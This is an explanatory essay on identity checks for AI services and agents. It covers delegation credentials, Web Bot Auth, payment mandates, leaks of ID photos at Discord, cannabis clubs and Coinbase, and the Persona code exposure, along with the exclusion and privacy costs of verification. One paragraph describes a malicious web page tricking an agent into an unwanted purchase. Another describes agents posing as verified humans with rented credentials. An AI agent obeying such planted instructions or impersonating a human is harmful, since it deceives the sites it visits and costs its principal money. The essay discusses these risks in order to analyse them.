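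Giving each owner a pseudonym for each site could also reveal that several agents have the same owner. At an online auction, a buyer might send ten agents to make low offers so that the seller lowers the price. If every agent has to carry its owner's pseudonym for that site, the seller can see that all ten offers come from one person without knowing who it is.

A delegation credential is a signed statement that a particular agent may do particular things for a particular person or firm until a certain date. Suppose a traveller lets an agent spend up to $200 on a train ticket by Friday. The agent shows the railway the credential and proves that it holds the key named in it. The railway can refuse a $500 purchase or one on Saturday, and it has a record of what the traveller agreed to.

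*Authenticated delegation*, a framework proposed in 2025, adapts OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with" buttons. It uses separate tokens to identify the user, describe the AI agent, and state what the user has allowed. Companies that already support the two standards could adopt it without replacing their login systems. But it has the same weaknesses as the login, so if a fraudster opened the user's account with a stolen identity, the delegation leads back to the victim.

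Web Bot Auth, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force is turning into a standard, lets a website find out who operates an automated program. The program signs its requests, and the website checks the signature against a public directory. The working group has left the end user out of scope, so a website could confirm that a request came from a particular company's agent service but would not learn which of the company's millions of customers had sent the agent. It would have to rely on the company to know its customers, much as a data centre relies on a reseller.

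Payment companies have gone further because they need to know who pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. Visa followed a month later with a protocol that builds on Web Bot Auth and helps merchants tell approved shopping agents from other bots. In 2026 the company Proof launched a credential that lets consumers verify their identity once and reuse the result at several organisations (Singal (2026), *Proof's VDC launch brings together banking regulation, reusable identity and AI agents*). World has outlined checks for agents that act on a person's behalf. These systems overlap, and a merchant may have to support several for some time.

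When an agent acts for a company, someone has to vouch for the company. The EU's wallet rules provide for official identity data for companies as well as people, so a company could one day sign its agents' permissions with a credential from its own government. The credential would show that the company is registered but not who owns it, so someone could use a shell company to send out agents with validly signed permissions.

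A valid delegation also doesn't show that the agent is doing what its principal wants. Instructions on a malicious web page may trick the agent into buying the wrong thing, and the purchase could still be within its permission. Any dispute would then be about whether the traveller, the agent's developer or the railway should bear the loss. The signed record shows what the traveller allowed, but not who was at fault.

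Nothing forces an agent to declare itself, and an undeclared agent can control an ordinary browser and pose as a human visitor. Automated programs generated more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, and a website that blocked every undeclared one would also block useful tools that nobody has updated to declare themselves. If the website asks for proof of personhood, the agent's operator can supply his own credential or rent someone else's, and the agent will pass as a verified human.

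## What verification costs in privacy and access

Few services accept credentials that hide the holder's name, so people who have to prove something online usually send a picture of a passport or licence, and often a selfie. Nearly all of these people are honest, so they bear most of the burden of catching impostors.

### Documents that leak

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had broken into a contractor that handled its customer support. The breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the contractor used to review appeals about users' ages (Discord, *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service*, 2025). The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos (SecurityWeek, *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*), but Discord called their numbers inflated. The contractor,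 5CA, denied that anyone had compromised its systems (BeyondMachines, *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information*, 2025).

Those users had sent documents as part of an appeal, and Anthropic has since adopted a similar process. Since July 2026, its privacy policy has let it ask some users for an ID, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. The company told reporters that this applies to a small group whose accounts it has flagged but not banned, and that it lets them appeal instead of losing their accounts (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)). This is better than a ban with no appeal, but people whom the company wrongly suspects have to hand over the most information.

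Minor identity checks can put important documents at risk. In June 2026 the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal reported 985,841 ID photos on a server that required no password. They belonged to members of cannabis clubs that used software from the Irish firm Nefos Solutions. Azdoufal had joined a club in Barcelona and taken its app apart. Boing Boing's *A million passports leaked online by marijuana club portal* reports that the server numbered members in sequence and returned a full profile to anyone who sent a basic request. Schneier (2026), in *One Million Passports Leaked Online*, pointed out that the clubs used a valuable credential, the passport, for a low-value door check. The profiles would also be awkward for members from countries where cannabis is illegal.

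Researchers at the news site Cybernews said they had found about a billion identity records from 26 countries in an unsecured database, which they linked to the verification company IDMerit. The company said that it does not store such data, that its partners had found no breach, and that the people who reported the problem had asked for money. Cybernews learned of that request only after publishing but stood by its findings (Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*). Nobody has shown publicly that criminals copied the records.

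### What researchers found at Persona

Persona checks identities for both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 16 February 2026, three security researchers reported that they had found 2,456 files of readable source code on a web address that Persona was preparing for government customers. The files described 269 kinds of check and included tools for comparing a selfie with pictures of politicians and for filing suspicious activity reports with FinCEN. Public certificate records also showed that a service with "openai-watchlistdb" in its address had been running since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI told customers about identity checks.

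The code shows that Persona's software can file reports, but not that anyone filed one about an OpenAI user. DL News went further and reported that, according to the researchers, the documents OpenAI users submitted also went directly to government agencies. Some readers connected the test site's name, Onyx, with a surveillance product of the same name that US immigration authorities had bought, but the researchers found no reference in the code to those authorities or the product.

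Persona's director of security called the exposure a mistake but said no customer data was on the site (Harris, 2026, *Post-incident review*). The files were a more readable version of code that every visitor's browser already downloads. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the exposure. Its chief executive, Rick Song, wrote that the OpenAI service compares only a name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, and keeps nothing. He also wrote that no OpenAI data reaches FinCEN through Persona, and that Onyx was named after a Pokémon.

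One of the researchers, vmfunc, published Song's emails in full in *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026) and notes that outsiders can't confirm most of his statements. But Song put them in writing and signed a declaration, so an audit or another leak could prove him wrong. By vmfunc's count, Song fully answered six of the researchers' 18 questions. He did not give an error rate for the liveness check or say whether police can obtain the records of people who were refused.

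In the Persona case, unlike Discord's, there is no evidence that anyone's documents leaked, but the case does show how little users know about the checks they go through. Song says that during a trial with Discord that lasted less than a month, Persona deleted people's data as soon as it had processed them, while a page that Discord later removed told users that their data might be kept for up to seven days (Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*).

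### How leaked documents feed new fraud

The simplest way to exploit stolen customer records is to pretend to be the company that lost them. Criminals bribed overseas support agents of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, for the details of 69,461 customers, including ID images, balances and transaction histories (The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*). They then posed as Coinbase staff and persuaded some customers to hand over their money (Fortune (2025)). A caller who knows a customer's balance and passport number is easy to believe. Coinbase refused to pay a ransom and promised to reimburse eligible victims. It also introduced extra ID checks on large withdrawals from flagged accounts (Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*), so customers whose IDs had leaked may have had to show them again.

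Criminals can also use stolen documents to pass other companies' checks. A study of 25 underground markets found ID scans sold with matching selfies from about $30 (SC Media's *Report reveals booming trade in fabricated dark web identities*). Gabrielius Bilkštys, a co-founder of the project behind the study, told Biometric Update that data breaches help supply the trade. The scan gives a fraudster a real name and document number that will match official records, and face-swapping software can copy the face in the selfie.

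A fraudster can use the same stolen documents and face images at many services, which lowers the cost of each attempt. A bank can replace a stolen card within days, but a passport may be valid for ten years, and its owner can't change their face. The documents a company collects to keep out impostors can therefore, if stolen, help impostors deceive other companies.

### People who can't pass a check

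More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity (World Bank's *Global progress in identification*), down from more than a billion in 2017. Over half are children whose births were never registered. In sub-Saharan Africa about 80% of adults have an ID, and in Niger men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one.

People without an ID can be excluded before anyone asks to see one. About 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card, and Anthropic's ordinary sign-up needs a phone number. AI companies also exclude whole countries. The code that vmfunc examined blocked Ukraine alongside countries under American sanctions, although Ukraine as a whole is not sanctioned. Persona did not explain this, and vmfunc thinks it may have been OpenAI's decision. One possible reason is that American sanctions cover the Russian-occupied parts of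 Ukraine, and blocking a country is easier than working out which region a user lives in.

Some people with valid documents fail verification. In a 2025 forum post, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a Californian signing as Mike L. says that Persona confirmed his identity on 8 August but OpenAI refused him anyway, with no reason and no second try. He was a customer in OpenAI's highest spending tier. In the *OpenAI Non-Announcement* thread, one developer describes submitting a blurry licence photo, after which every new attempt led to the same expired link. Another says he had bought credits to try the new models and couldn't use them. When one of them contacted Persona, it referred him back to OpenAI, whose support staff had not replied for days.

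People rarely post to say that a check went smoothly, so these accounts can't show how often checks fail, but they do show the harm a failure can do. An independent developer in the thread wrote that he now needed alternatives to OpenAI, even if they took time and energy, because an arbitrary ban could leave his own customers without a service. The General Services Administration study found that commercial products refuse many genuine people, and some groups more than others. A company that offers no second try will therefore shut out many honest customers.

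### Anonymous use

People have ordinary reasons to ask questions anonymously. Someone may want to know about a sexually transmitted disease or how to leave a violent partner. A journalist may be working on a leaked document, and a dissident may be translating a leaflet that is illegal where they live. A person's chat history with an AI model can reveal more than a list of searches, because people explain their circumstances to get a better answer.

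Most paying customers have already given a card and a billing address, so a document check changes less for them than for someone with a free account and a throwaway email address. The check still ties their accounts much more firmly to a real person. Anthropic promises not to use verification data to train its models or share it for marketing, but it will hand the data over when a valid legal process requires it. How much protection the need for a valid legal process gives depends on which government makes the request.

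A company can verify people without showing their names to other users. Song has a verified LinkedIn profile with no photograph, and when critics mocked him for it, he replied that people shouldn't have to show their faces to everyone to count as real. Shortly before, the researchers had published names they found in the code of his company, Persona. Song said some of the names belonged to interns and new graduates. The researchers took the names down after employees received threats.

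The best evidence that people hold back when they feel watched comes from research on government surveillance. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. Views fell by about 20%, although reading the articles was legal. Nobody seems to have measured how identity checks affect what people ask an AI model. The effect could be smaller, because a company is not a security agency, or larger, because the user has handed over a passport.

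From 2007, South Korea made large websites verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. The communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by less than one percentage point in the first year. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two of the country's most popular sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012, reasoning that it had not clearly reduced illegal posts, had pushed users towards foreign sites and had kept foreigners without a resident number from commenting. Because the law covered every commenter, it is better evidence against universal checks than against checks required only for a few dangerous activities.

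### When one company checks for many others

Persona verifies identities for OpenAI, Anthropic, LinkedIn, Roblox and the scooter company Lime. Suppose three services each use a different product, and each product refuses 10% of genuine people. If the errors were independent, one person in 1,000 would fail at all three. If all three services used the same product and it failed the same people every time, one in ten would. The real figure will usually be in between, since a worn licence causes trouble with every product.

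Song told vmfunc that more than 99% of matches with sanctions lists and lists of politically prominent people are false, and that the same person often gets a false match at every company they sign up with. By his figures, 20 entries on the lists cause over 40% of the false matches, presumably because they are common names. Persona's remedy is to compare the customer's face with public photographs of the listed person, if the client opts in and the customer consents. This may well help, but it means that an innocent person has to provide biometric data to clear their name. Persona sells this remedy, so it has an interest in describing the problem as severe.

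A refusal by one company doesn't automatically lead to a refusal by the next. Persona says that its clients choose the checks and make the decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, but Anthropic approved the security researcher whom OpenAI refused. Still, nothing described in the emails would stop clients from agreeing to share refusals in future. They would have good reason to, since a fraudster whom one company bans usually moves to another.

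Critics have also pointed out that the investor Peter Thiel has stakes in both Persona and Anthropic. His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in Persona, and Song denies having any contact with him. An investment like this makes people less willing to accept assurances they can't check, although it doesn't give the investor access to customers' passports.

### What happened in banking

A duty to check customers can lead banks to refuse some kinds of customer altogether, which the industry calls "de-risking". In 2013 Barclays told about 250 British money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home, and had to go to court to delay the closure. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of the money-transfer companies that answered said they could no longer get banking services. A 2017 survey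 for the Charity & Security Network found that about two thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with their banks. Most of these problems were delays, fees and extra paperwork, and only about 6% of the organisations had lost an account.

The FATF objected to these account closures in 2014, saying that banks should judge customers case by case. But the U.S. Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) found that the main reason for the closures was profit. For example, if a small money-transfer firm brings in $3,000 a year and monitoring it properly costs $5,000, a bank will close the account even if it thinks the firm is honest. The risk of a fine for missing a launderer gives the bank another reason to close the account, and it faces no fine for turning away a lawful customer.

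AI companies face a similar calculation with smaller sums. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, and an hour of a specialist's time on a disputed document could use up much of that. It would be cheaper to refuse every document from a country that produces many forgeries. But someone refused by an AI company can usually try another one or download an open-weight model, while someone without a bank account may struggle to receive wages. Refusals by AI companies will become more worrying if people come to need particular models for their work.

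### Keeping checks in proportion

Most proposals for limiting the loss of privacy and access recommend matching checks to risk, collecting as little data as possible, deleting it soon, allowing appeals and accepting several kinds of proof. These measures are all sensible, but most have drawbacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic already base their checks on risk to some extent, and Discord now says it can work out most users' ages from information it already has. But checks can spread, as OpenAI's have. A company that bases checks on risk has to say what the risk is and remove the check when the risk passes.

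Anthropic says it collects the minimum it needs to verify someone's identity, but it requires a physical document, which shows details such as an address or birthplace, and refuses digital licences that can reveal one fact at a time. During Discord's trial, the software blurred everything except the photograph and date of birth. *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* (Arlazarov, 2026) argues for systems that limit how much identity data outside companies receive or store.

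Early deletion limits the damage from a breach. Persona lets clients keep data for up to three years, and OpenAI's limit is one year. The table shows how many people's documents a thief could copy if a company checks a million people a year at a steady rate.

| Documents kept for | In a single day | Over five months of undetected access |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 3,000,000 | about 3,420,000 |
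| One year | 1,000,000 | about 1,420,000 |
| Seven days | about 19,000 | about 436,000 |

The third column matters because the Coinbase theft began in December 2024 and became public the following May. Deleting documents quickly helps much less against an insider who copies them as they arrive. It also conflicts with a company's need for some record to hear an appeal or notice that someone is reusing a passport, and with the requirement that American banks keep identifying details for five years after an account closes. One compromise is to delete the pictures and keep a scrambled version of the document number, which is enough to detect reuse.

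The law can restrict what a business does with the identity data it collects. A developer in the *OpenAI Non-Announcement* thread argued that OpenAI's check broke an Oregon law on scanning driving licences. The Oregon law, as quoted there, lets a business scan a licence to confirm the identity of someone who isn't paying in cash, but forbids it to store, sell or share what it reads. The law defines scanning as passing the card through a device, so it may not cover a photograph taken on a phone.

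Appeals need staff who can overrule the software, which OpenAI's support staff can't do. Accepting other kinds of proof, such as a statement from someone who knows the applicant, would help people without identity documents, but impostors who know which method is weakest will choose it. A company could limit the damage by restricting what people verified by these other methods can do at first.

### Whether the costs are worth paying

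Anthropic justifies checks by saying that responsible use of powerful technology "starts with knowing who is using it". Checks can also widen access, as they do in the vetted programmes for security researchers. A company that knows nothing about its users has to rely more on monitoring what they type, which also reduces their privacy.

The argument is strongest when a single misuse could do enormous harm. If a check on a million people costs each of them $10, counting their time, wrong refusals and the risk of a leak, the total is $10 million. A check meant to prevent a $1 billion disaster is worth that if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point. To break even against a $10 million fraud, it would have to prevent one that was otherwise certain to happen. This calculation is hard to apply because no AI company seems to have published an estimate of how much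 its checks reduce misuse.

Opponents doubt that identity checks prevent much abuse. After Coinbase's data breach, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, argued that collecting customers' identities does little to stop crime and that exchanges do it only because the law requires it (Crypto News Australia's *Coinbase Data Breach Exposes 69,461 Users, Sparks Regulatory Backlash*). He was talking about finance, and the rules cost his company money. But resellers of AI access also get past identity checks, and the same checks may block an honest developer whose licence photo is blurry.

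Mike L. objects in principle to identity checks for AI models. He compares OpenAI to a restaurant that demands a driving licence for its best burger, although no law restricts burgers. On this view, an AI model is a general tool for finding things out, and a company should no more ask for a passport than a bookshop would. The bookshop comparison works for the vast majority of requests, but it is weaker for a model that can break into a company's network, which a book can't do by itself. Someone could accept his argument for ordinary chat and still want checks on the few abilities that could do serious damage.

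Open-weight models reduce both the benefit of checking identities and the harm of wrongly refusing access. A person OpenAI wrongly refuses loses little if a free model is nearly as good, but much more if OpenAI's closed model is far ahead.
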